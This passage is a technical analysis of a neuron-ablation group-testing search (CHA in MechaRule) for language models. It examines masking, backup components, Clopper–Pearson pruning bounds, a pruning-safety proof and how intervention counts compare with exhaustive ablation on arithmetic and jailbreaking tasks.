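Ablating the 475 neurons in layer 4 spoils nearly every correct answer. Ablating just one half of them does too, and a single neuron in that half spoils 97% of the correct answers on one slice and all of them on the other. The remaining half has a strength of 0.19, and its two strongest neurons reach 0.15 and 0.11. This is close to a failure of separation, because a slightly stronger joint effect would have made the half positive even though none of its neurons reached 0.2. The search still split this half because, allowing for sampling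 error, its true strength could have been as high as 0.30.

Layer 4 also shows why sequential bifurcation's subtraction shortcut would be risky here. The whole group and its stronger half both have a strength of 1.00, so subtracting one from the other suggests that the weaker half has no effect, but ablating that half alone flips up to 19% of the answers.

Sovrano and colleagues present layer 26 as an example of overlap, and the results for the 860-neuron group support this. On the slice that does not match the rule, one neuron in the group flips 0.57 of the prompts and another flips 0.46, but the whole group flips only 0.61. If the group flips every prompt that any of its members flips, these two neurons must overlap on at least 0.57 + 0.46 − 0.61 = 0.42 of the prompts, which is nearly all of those the weaker one flips.

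The 231-neuron group is less convincing. Ablating its two strongest neurons separately flips 0.19 and 0.21 of the prompts on that slice, and ablating the whole group flips 0.40, exactly the sum. On that slice, the two neurons might not flip any of the same prompts.

In layer 12, ablating one neuron corrects 29% of the wrong answers on the matching slice, compared with 35% for ablating its whole group of 237 neurons. A neuron's effect can therefore remain detectable in a large group, even in the negative regime.

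These groups are examples hand-picked from branches that the search followed down to single neurons. If a group had masked its only agonist, the search would have stopped early on that branch, so no such group could be among these examples. The examples make overtopping credible, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### Neurons that cancel, add up or replace each other

A toy model can break both conditions. Suppose the model answers correctly when its margin, the right answer's score minus the best wrong answer's score, is above zero. The margin is 1 on every prompt in the positive regime, and each neuron adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

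Suppose neuron *p* adds 2 to the margin and neuron *q* subtracts 2. Ablating *p* lowers the margin to −1 and flips every prompt, so *p* is an agonist with the maximum strength of 1. Ablating *q* raises the margin to 3. Ablating both leaves the margin at 1 and flips nothing, so the group has a strength of zero and masks *p*. The same happens with any *q* that subtracts more than 1, so the cancellation does not have to be exact.

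In group-testing theory, *q* is an inhibitor. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) defines inhibitors as items that make a group test negative even when it contains a positive item, like a substance that stops a chemical reaction. Inhibitors in that model always do this, whereas *q* does it only if its effect is large enough.

Sequential bifurcation avoids cancellation by assuming that the experimenter knows the direction of every effect. Sovrano and colleagues have only gradient-based estimates of the directions, and use the estimated signs to make the first split in each layer. If the signs are right, *p* and *q* end up in different halves. But the search tests the whole layer before that split, so cancellation could still hide *p* at the first test.

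Separation fails if, for example, ten neurons each add 0.15 to the margin. Removing any one of them leaves a margin of 0.85, so none is an agonist, but removing seven lowers it to −0.05 and flips every prompt. Chen and colleagues call this kind of combination an ADDER gate. Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic similarly, as many small heuristics that add up to the right answer, so this failure is realistic.

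Backup neurons also violate separation. Suppose that either of two neurons, *r* and *s*, can add 2 to the margin, but together they still add only 2. Ablating one leaves the margin at 1, and ablating both lowers it to −1. Chen and colleagues call this an OR gate, and in their experiments such gates typically linked several backup paths for the same function.

Neither *r* nor *s* is an agonist, so exhaustive ablation misses them too. A group search would find the pair positive, split it, and find each neuron negative. It would return the same list as exhaustive ablation, but its records would also show a positive group with two negative halves. This pattern suggests that some neurons matter only in combination, although a borderline result or sampling error could also produce it. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (2018) covers a related problem, complex group testing,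 in which particular sets of items make a test positive.

### Cancellation in GPT-2

Researchers have studied such interactions mainly in attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. A common example is a task given to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. The prompt mentions two people, repeats one name, and stops where the other name should come next. The margin here is the right name's score minus the repeated name's score.

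Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablated heads on 1,000 of these prompts, using replacement values from prompts with no repeated name. Ablating the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as the circuit for this task lowered the margin by an average of 4.75, compared with 3.68 for ablating all 144 heads. Ablating all the heads had a smaller effect than ablating the 26 on 860 prompts.

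Most of this pattern comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Ablating them lowers the margin by 1.44 if the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already ablated. Effects on the margin are therefore not monotone here, so masking could occur. But no masking is a weaker requirement than monotonicity. A group whose ablation lowers the margin by 3.68 still has a large effect, so a group test could easily remain positive.

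Components with opposite effects also don't necessarily cancel. Ablating one harmful head raised the margin by 1.25, which makes it look like neuron *q*. But after Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, which are some of the heads that normally write the right name to the output, ablating the harmful head lowered the margin by 0.27. The head's harm depended on the name movers, so adding it to a group that already contained all of them would have made the group's effect larger.

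### Self-repair and backups

Ablation can also change what the remaining parts of a model do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport someone played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with values from other prompts.

Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot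 be the only cause.

Self-repair makes individual components look less important than they are. It can also violate the separation condition, because ablating a component together with its backup may have a large effect even if ablating either one alone does not. The late MLP layers may violate the no-masking condition, since ablating a component that raises the answer's score together with one that lowers it could leave the score almost unchanged.

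In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured backups more closely, using the GPT-2 task with two names. Setting the outputs of the three main name movers to zero lowered the intact model's margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, although those heads had directly contributed about 2.52. Eight known backup heads supplied only about half of the compensation. Their contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39.

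Ablating the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. In the union-of-flips model, a group's effect cannot exceed that sum. The experiment measured margins, so it doesn't test the model directly, but the result is a clear sign that separation may fail. If the threshold were between the largest single effect and the joint effect, the group of eleven heads would test positive without containing an agonist.

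Conditional co-ablation is a method for finding such backups once researchers know the main components. Gong and colleagues ablated each of the other 141 heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name movers switched off. They then ranked the heads by how much more effect each had with the name movers off. This takes 284 evaluations of the prompt set, including two for reference.

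A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a ranking by ordinary single ablation. When the researchers switched off other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular name movers, not to damage in general. When the researchers switched off the name movers but held the eight backups at their original outputs so that they could not compensate, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

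Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the case they construct, the two have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated. Exhaustive ablation would give both a strength of zero, however many prompts it used.

### Evidence from neurons, and the role of layers

Attention heads are much larger than neurons, but the six hidden units that Shilov and colleagues linked to the word "an" in Llama-3.1-8B are similarly redundant. Removing any one of them did almost nothing, but removing a particular pair raised the divergence from the original predictions to 0.65, and removing a third unit as well raised it to 2.20. One unit alone preserves most of the group's effect, yet the others can replace even that one. A group test on all six could therefore come back positive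 without an agonist, so separation may fail here too. The researchers had already switched off the other MLP units in those layers, which may include further backups.

Other evidence is closer to the union model. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on data from biological cells instead of text. On average, ablating a pair of related internal features had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and ablating a triple had 0.59 times. No combination exceeded that sum. Such overlap keeps group effects from growing quickly, but this is weak evidence about language models, where Gong and colleagues found the opposite pattern among name movers and their backups.

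Redundancy between layers matters less for the search by Sovrano and colleagues than one might expect from these results, because every group in their tree comes from a single layer. The six units in the "an" group are in six different layers, so a layer-by-layer search on hidden units would never group any two of them, and they could not produce a misleading positive result together.

Neurons in the same layer can still interact, because later layers process their combined output nonlinearly. Pooling neurons across layers would add more opportunities for cancellation and misleading positives, and it would save very few interventions. In a 28-layer model, starting with one group for the whole model instead of one per layer could save at most 27.

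## The halving search and its confidence-bound pruning

Sovrano and colleagues call their search contrastive hierarchical ablation (CHA). It uses a halving tree for each layer. Each test uses a small sample of prompts from the two slices, so a group's observed strength may be well below its true strength on all the prompts in those slices. CHA therefore discards a group only if the sample makes a true strength of τ or more implausible.

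CHA is one of four stages in MechaRule, which Sovrano and colleagues presented at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. The pipeline first learns the rules that define the slices, using yes-or-no prompt features that a language model helps to propose. Next, it picks a small, varied set of test prompts from each slice and shortens the list of neurons with EAP-IG, the gradient-based filter. CHA then searches only the remaining neurons, called the candidate set, so it cannot find any that the filter wrongly removed. Finally, for each neuron that CHA returns, the rule learner looks for a rule that predicts which prompts flip when that neuron is ablated.

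### The search step by step

The search runs separately for each rule and each regime, with up to 64 test prompts per slice.

```
for each layer:
    search(all candidate neurons in the layer)

search(group):
    ablate every neuron in the group together
    run the model on the test prompts from both slices
    u₊ = upper bound on the flip rate for prompts that match the rule
    u₋ = upper bound on the flip rate for prompts that do not
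    if max(u₊, u₋) < τ:
        return nothing                  # prune the group
    if the group is a single neuron:
        return that neuron
    split the group into two halves
    return the results of search(half 1) and search(half 2)
```

Each call to the search function costs one intervention. Suppose a layer has eight candidates, numbered 1 to 8. On the matching slice, ablating neuron 3 flips 20 of the 64 prompts and ablating neuron 6 flips 5 others. The remaining neurons flip nothing, nothing flips on the other slice, and groups follow the union-of-flips model. The search then goes as follows:

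1. Ablating all eight neurons flips 25 prompts, so CHA splits the group.
2. Neurons 5 to 8 flip 5 prompts, which is few enough to discard all four together. Neurons 1 to 4 flip 20, so CHA splits them.
3. Neurons 1 and 2 flip nothing, and CHA discards them. Neurons 3 and 4 flip 20.
4. CHA tests neurons 3 and 4 separately, discards neuron 4 and returns neuron 3.

This takes seven interventions, only one fewer than exhaustive ablation, but the saving is much larger in a layer with thousands of neurons.

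CHA tests both halves of every group it splits, so a neuron in one half whose ablation spoils every answer cannot mask a weaker agonist in the other half. At worst, it makes the larger groups that contain both neurons test positive, and the search continues towards both.

The pruning does not use selectivity, the gap between a neuron's flip rates on matching prompts and on the others. A neuron that flips 60% of the matching prompts and 5% of the others is more informative about the rule than one that flips all of both, but CHA returns both neurons. Sovrano and colleagues record each returned neuron's selectivity and use it in later analyses.

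### Why observed strength is not enough

A simpler search would discard every group with an observed strength below 0.2. With 64 prompts per slice, that means any group that flips at most 12 prompts in every slice.

Suppose a group's true flip rate is exactly 0.2 on one slice and zero on the other. A random sample of 64 prompts from the first slice has a 48% chance of containing 12 or fewer flips. Each test in the simpler search would therefore discard a borderline agonist almost half the time, and an agonist in a layer of 1,536 neurons has to pass 11 or 12 tests.

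CHA avoids most of these losses by comparing τ with an upper confidence bound, the largest flip rate still compatible with the sample at a chosen error level. It therefore split the weaker half of layer 4 in Qwen2-7B even though that half's observed strength was only 0.19.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The bound comes from a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the one-sided version. If X of n prompts flip, the upper bound at error level a is the rate p that solves

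C(n, 0)(1 − p)ⁿ + C(n, 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, X)p^X(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ = a

The left side is the probability of seeing X or fewer flips when the true rate is p. This probability falls as p rises, so if the true rate were above the bound, the probability of X or fewer flips would be below a. If nothing flips, the bound is 1 − a^(1/n). For other counts, it is the 1 − a quantile of a beta distribution with parameters X + 1 and n − X, which statistical software can compute.

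Sovrano and colleagues set α to 0.05 for each group and split it equally between the two slices, so a is 0.025. They calculate one bound per slice and compare the larger bound with τ. The table shows the results for one slice of 64 prompts.

| Flips | Observed rate | Chance of so few flips if the true rate is 0.2 | Upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00006% | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.05% | 0.131 |
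| 6 | 0.094 | 1.8% | 0.193 |
| 7 | 0.109 | 4.2% | 0.212 |
| 12 | 0.188 | 48% | 0.305 |

The cut-off lies between 6 and 7 flips, where the probability in the third column passes 2.5%. CHA therefore keeps a group if 7 or more prompts flip on either slice, and otherwise discards it.

This makes sampling error a problem mainly for borderline agonists. The chance of losing a group in one test falls from as much as 48% to at most 1.8% if the group's true strength is exactly 0.2. If the true strength is 0.3, the chance is below 0.01%. When CHA loses agonists much stronger than 0.2, masking is a more likely explanation than sampling error.

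The drawback is that CHA splits more groups that contain no agonists. A group with a true flip rate of 0.1 on one slice and zero on the other has a 46% chance of reaching 7 flips. When it does, the search runs at least two more interventions, unless the group is a single neuron.

The cut-off also depends heavily on the threshold and the number of prompts. CHA could discard groups with up to 23 flips per slice at τ = 0.5, but only those with at most one at τ = 0.1. This helps to explain why Sovrano and colleagues advise against τ = 0.1, at which the search took nearly as much computation as brute force. If either slice has 16 prompts or fewer, the upper bound stays above 0.2 even with no flips, so CHA cannot discard anything.

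### How cautious the bound is

As Thulin explains, the Clopper–Pearson method keeps the chance of error at or below the stated level for every possible true rate. The actual chance is often noticeably lower because the number of flips must be a whole number. Here, a cut-off of 6 flips gives an error of 1.8% and a cut-off of 7 gives 4.2%, so the search must use 6 to stay within a 2.5% limit.

Other valid bounds can be much looser. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) use the Clopper–Pearson bound to limit the error rate among the answers a language model is confident enough to give, and note that the simpler Hoeffding inequality could replace it. For 64 prompts at the 0.025 level, Hoeffding's bound is the observed rate plus 0.17. With that bound, CHA could discard only groups with at most one flip per slice, so using the exact Clopper–Pearson bound saves many interventions.

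Splitting α between the slices makes CHA more cautious than necessary. The combined bound can be too low only if the bound for the slice with the higher true flip rate is too low. CHA could therefore use the full 0.05 on each slice and still limit the error for the group to 5%, which would let it discard groups with 7 flips as well.

### What CHA returns

CHA applies the same rule to single neurons. For example, it kept a neuron in layer 4 of Qwen2-7B that flipped 7 of 64 prompts. The observed rate of 11% was only slightly more than half the threshold, but the upper bound was 21%.

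The output therefore lists neurons that could be agonists, given the sampling error. One version of the team's pseudocode ends with a stricter step that returns a single neuron only if its observed strength reaches τ. That step would remove the neuron in layer 4.

For stronger evidence that a neuron is an agonist, Sovrano and colleagues recommend checking that a lower confidence bound exceeds τ, with a correction for the number of neurons tested. Even without the correction, a lower bound at the 0.025 level exceeds 0.2 only if at least 20 of 64 prompts (31%) flip. Neurons with 7 to 19 flips fall in the uncertain range. Researchers could retest them on a larger set of new prompts, which would take little compute because each returned neuron needs only one intervention.

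### The pruning-safety theorem

Sovrano and colleagues prove that CHA is unlikely to discard any true agonist under three assumptions:

- **Fixed regime.** Every test uses the same regime and the same definitions of flip rate and strength.
- **No masking.** Every group in the tree that contains an agonist has a true strength of at least τ.
- **Valid error budget.** Each group A has an error level α_A. Whatever the earlier tests have shown, the chance that the group's true strength exceeds its upper bound is at most α_A. The levels of all the groups in the tree add up to at most α_tot.

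The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α_tot, CHA discards no group that contains an agonist, and so tests every agonist individually. The proof has four steps:

1. Call a bound misleading if it is below the group's true strength. By the third assumption, the chance that CHA tests group A and gets a misleading bound is at most α_A.
2. The chance of getting at least one misleading bound anywhere in the tree is at most the sum of these chances, and so at most α_tot. This is true even if the errors are correlated.
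3. Suppose no bound is misleading, and consider any agonist. Every group that contains it has a true strength of at least τ, because there is no masking. Its upper bound is therefore at least τ too, so CHA does not discard it.
4. The search starts with the whole candidate set of the layer, which contains the agonist. Whenever CHA splits a group that contains the agonist, one of the halves contains it, and CHA tests that half. The groups keep shrinking until the agonist is alone.

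The proof holds whether a group contains one dominant neuron or many weak ones, as long as the group's strength is at least τ whenever it includes an agonist. It does not require additive effects or overtopping.

The theorem assumes that masking is absent but does not show that it is. Testing more prompts would not recover a masked agonist, because it would only make the estimate of the group's low strength more precise.

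The theorem also does not limit the number of interventions, since a search that never discarded anything would test every agonist too. To limit that number, Sovrano and colleagues need to assume separation, error-free tests and balanced splits.

The guarantee also covers only agonists that CHA might miss, not weak neurons that it might return. If the last step requires an observed strength of at least τ, an agonist can pass every group test and still fail at the end because of an unlucky sample.

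### One error budget for the whole tree

The theorem requires all groups to share one error budget, but in their experiments Sovrano and colleagues give every group an error level of 0.05, however many groups the tree contains. For a layer of 1,536 neurons, the levels of all 3,071 possible groups add up to about 154. Since no probability can exceed 1, the theorem provides no guarantee at these levels.

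The simplest way to satisfy the assumption is to divide 0.05 evenly among the 3,071 groups. Each group gets about 0.000016, and each slice gets half of that, about 0.000008. If a slice's true flip rate is 0.2, the chance of no flips among 64 prompts is

0.8⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0000006

which is below the limit. The chance of at most one flip is about 0.0000107, which is above it. CHA could therefore discard a group only if not a single prompt flipped on either slice. One flip would put the upper bound at 0.204, just over the threshold.

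Ablating hundreds of neurons together will often flip at least one of 128 prompts, even if none of the neurons is an agonist. Under the strict rule, CHA would have to split every such group and return every individual neuron that flipped even one prompt. Sovrano and colleagues report that sharing the budget across the tree was much less effective in their experiments, because the bounds became too loose to rule out many groups.

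A guarantee for the whole model would be harder still, because it would have to cover all 85,988 groups in the trees for Qwen2-1.5B's 28 layers. If those groups shared the 0.05 evenly, the upper bound would be 0.21 even when nothing flipped, so CHA could never discard a group. The search would then take 85,988 interventions, about twice as many as exhaustive ablation.

An uneven division makes better use of the error budget. One option in the team's pseudocode is to halve the allowed error at every split. The 1,536-neuron tree has 12 levels, so the whole layer could start with an allowed error of 0.05/12. The number of groups at most doubles from one level to the next, while the error allowed for each group halves, so each level uses at most 0.05/12 and the total stays within 0.05.

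The table shows the largest number of flips, out of 64 on each slice, at which CHA can still discard a group under this schedule and under each of the other two rules.

| Level of the tree | Neurons per group | Fixed 0.05 per group | Budget halved at each split | Budget shared evenly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,536 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 768 to 384 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 192 to 96 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
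| 5–7 | 48 to 12 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8–11 | 6 to 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The halving schedule is most lenient for the largest groups, where discarding one saves the most work. But these groups are also the most likely to flip several prompts, so the schedule may still require many extra splits.

More prompts would also help. With about 240 per slice, the evenly shared budget would let CHA discard groups with observed flip rates of up to about 9%, nearly the same cut-off as 6 flips out of 64. Each intervention would then require almost four times as many answers from the model. The extra computation might be worthwhile for researchers who need the guarantee for a single layer and have good reason to rule out masking.

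### Reusing the same prompts

The fixed level may wrongly prune fewer agonists than the failed guarantee suggests. Suppose an agonist has to pass 12 tests, and each group containing it has a true flip rate of exactly 0.2 on one slice and zero on the other. If every test used a new random sample, the agonist would pass all 12 only about 80% of the time.

However, Sovrano and colleagues reuse the same prompts for many groups, which makes the errors strongly correlated. This helps in the union-of-flips model, because every group that contains a neuron flips all the prompts that the neuron flips alone. CHA can then lose a neuron only if it would also have rejected that neuron when tested alone. For an agonist at the threshold, the chance of this is at most 1.8% for the whole search, not for each test.

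The disadvantage is that one bad sample can affect the results for many neurons. If several agonists matter only for sums with a particular kind of operand, and the sample contains too few of those sums, CHA may miss all of those agonists. Rerunning the search with the same prompts would not reveal the problem.

Reusing prompts also makes the theorem's third assumption difficult to check, because it concerns the chance of an error given all the earlier results. If the researchers fix the tree and the error levels before the search starts, they can instead add up the chances of a misleading bound for every group in the tree, including those that CHA never tests, regardless of the order of the tests. A guarantee can therefore still hold when prompts are reused, but not if all 3,071 groups are given an error level of 0.05.

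### Choosing prompts for variety

The Clopper–Pearson calculation assumes that the number of flips results from independent random draws. Wang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for their guarantee about wrong answers, which requires the questions used to set the confidence cut-off to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions the model will be given later.

To choose test prompts, MechaRule represents each prompt by the language model's internal state at the last token, compresses that state to 32 numbers, and selects prompts spread out across the resulting space. It also pairs prompts that match the rule with similar prompts that do not, so differences between the two groups are less likely to come from unrelated features.

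Sovrano and colleagues prefer to spread out the selection because a random sample may contain too few prompts of rare but important kinds. But this can also give rare prompts more weight than they have in the full slice. If an ablation mostly affects common prompts, the sample may understate its flip rate, and the upper bound does not account for this error. The 5% level is therefore only nominal, and they describe their procedure as empirical pruning guided by confidence bounds, not as certification.

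Even without a valid error level, the bound still protects against some partial masking. On a fixed set of 64 prompts per slice, a neuron with an observed strength of at least 0.2 flips 13 or more prompts on one of the slices, but CHA discards a group only if it flips 6 or fewer on both. CHA would therefore discard this neuron's group only if the other neurons in it undid at least 7 of those flips, or more if the group also flipped other prompts.

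## How many interventions the search needs

CHA keeps every group that could plausibly contain an agonist, so it needs more interventions than the error-free searches of group-testing theory. Sovrano and colleagues ran CHA and exhaustive ablation on the same neurons and counted the interventions each required.

### Ten matched comparisons

The team compared the two searches on arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B and GPT-J, and on jailbreaking in the two Qwen2 models. Each of these five pairs of task and model has a positive and a negative regime, which makes ten comparisons. Within a comparison, both searches used the same candidate set, rule and threshold of 0.2.

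CHA normally runs under several rules, five for arithmetic and three for jailbreaking. The team had exhaustive results for only one rule per comparison, so they kept only CHA's results for that rule. Otherwise they would have compared one exhaustive run with the combined output of several CHA searches.

The table shows CHA's cost as a percentage of the cost of exhaustive ablation, and the number of agonists that exhaustive ablation found.

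| Behaviour | Model | Regime | Cost of CHA | Agonists |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-1.5B | positive | 2.63% | 38 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-7B and GPT-J | positive | 3.0% on average | 160 and 398 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B and GPT-J | negative | 0.8% on average | 168, 23 and 16 |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-7B | positive | 2.81% | 140 |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-1.5B | positive | 10.27% | 236 |
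| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-7B | negative | 0.04% | 8 |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-1.5B | negative | 0.14% | 11 |

In the abstract of their conference paper, Sovrano and colleagues report that CHA needs, on average, 2.14% as many interventions as exhaustive ablation. The plain mean of the ten comparisons is 2.42%, so 2.14% must be another kind of average. It fits a pooled ratio, CHA's total interventions divided by the exhaustive total, though this is an inference from the numbers. Pooling would be expected to lower the average because it gives more weight to models with more candidates, and the highest percentage comes from the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B. That model has 1,536 MLP-output coordinates per layer, compared with 3,584 in Qwen2-7B and 4,096 in GPT-J.

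Both averages combine two very different regimes. The plain mean is 4.35% in the positive regime and 0.49% in the negative one. Anyone searching for neurons that break a behaviour can therefore expect to need about twice as many interventions as the reported average, and possibly many more.

### When a low cost is a bad sign

The searches with the fewest interventions used so few mostly because they stopped early. Qwen2-7B has 100,352 MLP-output coordinates. Even if all of them were candidates, 0.04% would be only about 40 interventions. CHA has to test each of the model's 28 layers at least once, so it probably discarded most layers after one test. It found none of the eight agonists.

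The 0.14% comparison can be checked against the counting bound, the smallest number of yes-or-no tests needed to guarantee finding every agonist. If all 43,008 coordinates of Qwen2-1.5B are candidates, the bound for 11 agonists is about 144 tests. CHA used about 60, too few for any search to reliably find 11 agonists in arbitrary positions, and it found one. Testing the 28 layers and then following one agonist down to a single neuron takes about 50 interventions, which leaves about ten for the rest of the model.

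These searches lower the average number of interventions, but they found almost none of the 791 agonists, out of 1,198, that CHA found across all ten comparisons. The intervention counts from the positive regime are more informative because CHA found most of the agonists there.

### Comparing the counts with theory

The arithmetic search in Qwen2-1.5B had 43,008 candidates and needed 2.63% as many interventions, or about 1,130. If the jailbreaking run had the same number of candidates, its 10.27% would be about 4,420 interventions.

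*The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) gives formulas for the maximum number of tests in two classical searches. To find k positives among N items, Hwang's generalized binary splitting needs at most log₂ C(N, k) + k tests, and repeated binary splitting needs at most k⌈log₂ N⌉. The table applies these formulas to the two positive-regime searches in Qwen2-1.5B. It also includes an error-free halving tree, which splits each of the 28 layers separately and never splits a group that contains no agonist.

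| Method | Arithmetic, 38 agonists | Jailbreaking, 236 agonists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counting bound | 436 | 2,107 |
| Hwang's binary splitting | 474 | 2,343 |
| Repeated binary splitting | 608 | 3,776 |
| Halving tree, average for random positions | 761 | 3,611 |
| Halving tree, worst case | 844 | 4,172 |
| CHA | about 1,130 | about 4,420 |
| Exhaustive ablation | 43,008 | 43,008 |

Counting splits gives the worst case for the halving tree, since each split adds two tests. With 38 agonists, at most 28 groups can be positive at the top of the trees, one per layer, and at most 38 at each of the next ten levels. That makes at most 28 + 380 = 408 splits. Including the 28 tests at the top of the trees, the search needs at most 28 + 2 × 408 = 844 tests.

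CHA took 2.6 times as many interventions as the counting bound in arithmetic and 2.1 times as many in jailbreaking. Aldridge and colleagues call the inverse of this ratio the rate and use it to measure the bits of information a search gains per test. A yes-or-no test can provide at most one bit. CHA's rates would be 0.39 in arithmetic and 0.48 in jailbreaking if it had found every agonist, but it missed some. In jailbreaking it found 190 of the 236. The counting bound for 190 agonists is about 1,755 interventions, which lowers the rate to 0.40.

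### Where the extra interventions go

In arithmetic, CHA used about 700 more interventions than the counting bound. Roughly half of this excess comes from the design of the tree. Even without errors, a halving tree would need 761 tests on average, 325 more than the bound, mainly because it tests both halves of every positive group instead of inferring some of the results.

The other 370 or so interventions come from splitting groups that contain no agonist. Some of these splits must have happened, because an error-free tree with even splits needs at most 844 tests. The 286 interventions beyond that maximum require at least 143 unnecessary splits. The true number of unnecessary splits is probably higher, because CHA uses fewer interventions whenever it wrongly discards a group that contains an agonist.

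The two likely causes are failures of separation and the cautious confidence bound, which also keeps single neurons that fall short of the threshold. A neuron that alone flips 7 to 12 of the 64 prompts can lead the search to the bottom of the tree, which takes up to 22 interventions. About twenty such neurons would explain the 370. The published counts do not show how much each cause contributed.

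Some excess is unavoidable when tests can give wrong results. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) describes a lower bound for searches in which every result has the same chance of being wrong. With a 5% chance of error, each test provides at most 0.71 bits instead of one, which would raise the bound for arithmetic from 436 to about 610 tests. CHA's errors are instead common for groups near the threshold and rare for the others, and repeating a test on the same prompts would give the same result. The noisy bound is therefore only a rough guide, but it suggests that 436 tests was never a realistic target.

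### More agonists, smaller savings

CHA used about 30 interventions per agonist in arithmetic and 19 in jailbreaking. Jailbreaking needed fewer because agonists that are close together in the tree share the tests on the large groups above them. The total number of interventions rises with the number of agonists, while exhaustive ablation always needs the same number. Exhaustive ablation needed 38 times as many interventions as CHA when there were 38 agonists, but only about ten times as many when there were 236.

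The size of the model has the opposite effect. Doubling the number of neurons in each layer adds one level to each tree, or about two interventions per agonist, whereas it doubles the number of interventions in exhaustive ablation. If larger models do not have many more agonists, CHA should need a smaller fraction of the interventions used in exhaustive ablation as models grow. This prediction comes from the structure of the search, since the largest model in the comparisons has only about 7 billion parameters.

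### Raising the threshold

Sovrano and colleagues also varied τ for arithmetic in Qwen2-1.5B. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the search from 824 group evaluations to 225, and the neurons it returned from 32 to 12.

A higher threshold reduces the number of interventions in two ways. Fewer neurons qualify as agonists (17 instead of 38 in the exhaustive run for the positive regime), so the search has fewer paths to follow. CHA can also discard groups with larger effects, which avoids many of the unnecessary splits caused by weak effects adding up within a group.

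The team reports these two intervention counts as 1.0% and 0.3%, but 824 and 225 are 1.9% and 0.5% of 43,008. The reported percentages match a denominator of 85,988, the number of groups in the complete halving trees of all 28 layers. They therefore seem to compare CHA with a tree search that never discards anything, not with exhaustive ablation. The percentages to use alongside the ten matched comparisons are 1.9% and 0.5%.

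The team also gives 85,988 as the number of coordinates the gradient filter retains under a doubled budget. Qwen2-1.5B has only 43,008 MLP-output coordinates, so that count probably includes groups too.

Even 1.9% is lower than the 2.63% in the matched comparison for the same model, behaviour and threshold. The figure of 824 evaluations is probably an average over several searches, including some in the negative regime, which takes fewer evaluations. The figure of 225 at the higher threshold also suggests an average, because it is odd, and a single search that starts with one test in each of 28 layers and adds two with every split always takes an even number of tests.

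### What the count leaves out

At 128 prompts each, the 1,130 interventions for arithmetic require about 145,000 answers from the model, compared with 5.5 million for exhaustive ablation. The 145,000 figure covers only the search and excludes model use elsewhere in the pipeline.

Before the search starts, MechaRule needs a record of which problems the intact model gets right, and it derives its rules from the full set of arithmetic prompts. There are 90,000 prompts each for addition, subtraction and multiplication, and 89,401 for division, where the operands cannot be zero. The model must answer all 359,401, which is as many answers as 2,800 interventions require and more than twice as many as the search itself requires. Exhaustive ablation on the same slices needs the same preparation. If both totals include it, CHA's total in this comparison rises from 2.6% to 8.6% of the exhaustive total.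 A smaller sample of prompts might be enough to learn good rules, so some of this preparation may be avoidable.

The gradient filter takes much less computation. By default, EAP-IG calculates gradients at 20 points between the two prompts in each pair. It uses up to 128 pairs, which makes up to 2,560 gradient calculations. Each takes very roughly three times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, so the whole filter takes about as much as 60 interventions.

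With CHA, however, the filter also saves less. In one test, halving the filter's budget reduced the candidates in Qwen2-1.5B from 43,008 to 25,000. That would save exhaustive ablation 18,000 interventions. It removes less than one level of the tree from a halving search with 38 agonists, which saves about 60 interventions, or roughly as much computation as the filter itself uses. The filter may still be useful because CHA takes the signs for its first split from the gradients, but it does little to shorten the search and could remove agonists.

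Searching under several rules reduces CHA's advantage further. Five searches at 1,130 interventions each would take 5,650. Exhaustive ablation records which prompts each neuron flips, so a single run could give every neuron's strength under all five rules if the test set included enough matching and non-matching prompts for each. CHA's five searches would then take 13% as many interventions as the exhaustive run, although the shared test set might have to be larger than 128 prompts. CHA could also reuse results, but only for groups that come up in more than one search.

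Exhaustive ablation could also stop early on neurons that have no effect. If a neuron flips none of the first 17 prompts on either slice, its upper confidence bound is below 0.2, by the same calculation that CHA uses. Discarding it then takes 34 answers instead of 128. If nearly all neurons could be discarded this quickly, exhaustive ablation would need about 27% as many answers as before, and an unchanged CHA search would need about 10% as many as this shortened exhaustive ablation. CHA could use the same shortcut for inactive groups, and could stop testing a large group as soon as seven prompts flip on one slice. CHA's remaining advantage would depend on how often each search can stop early.

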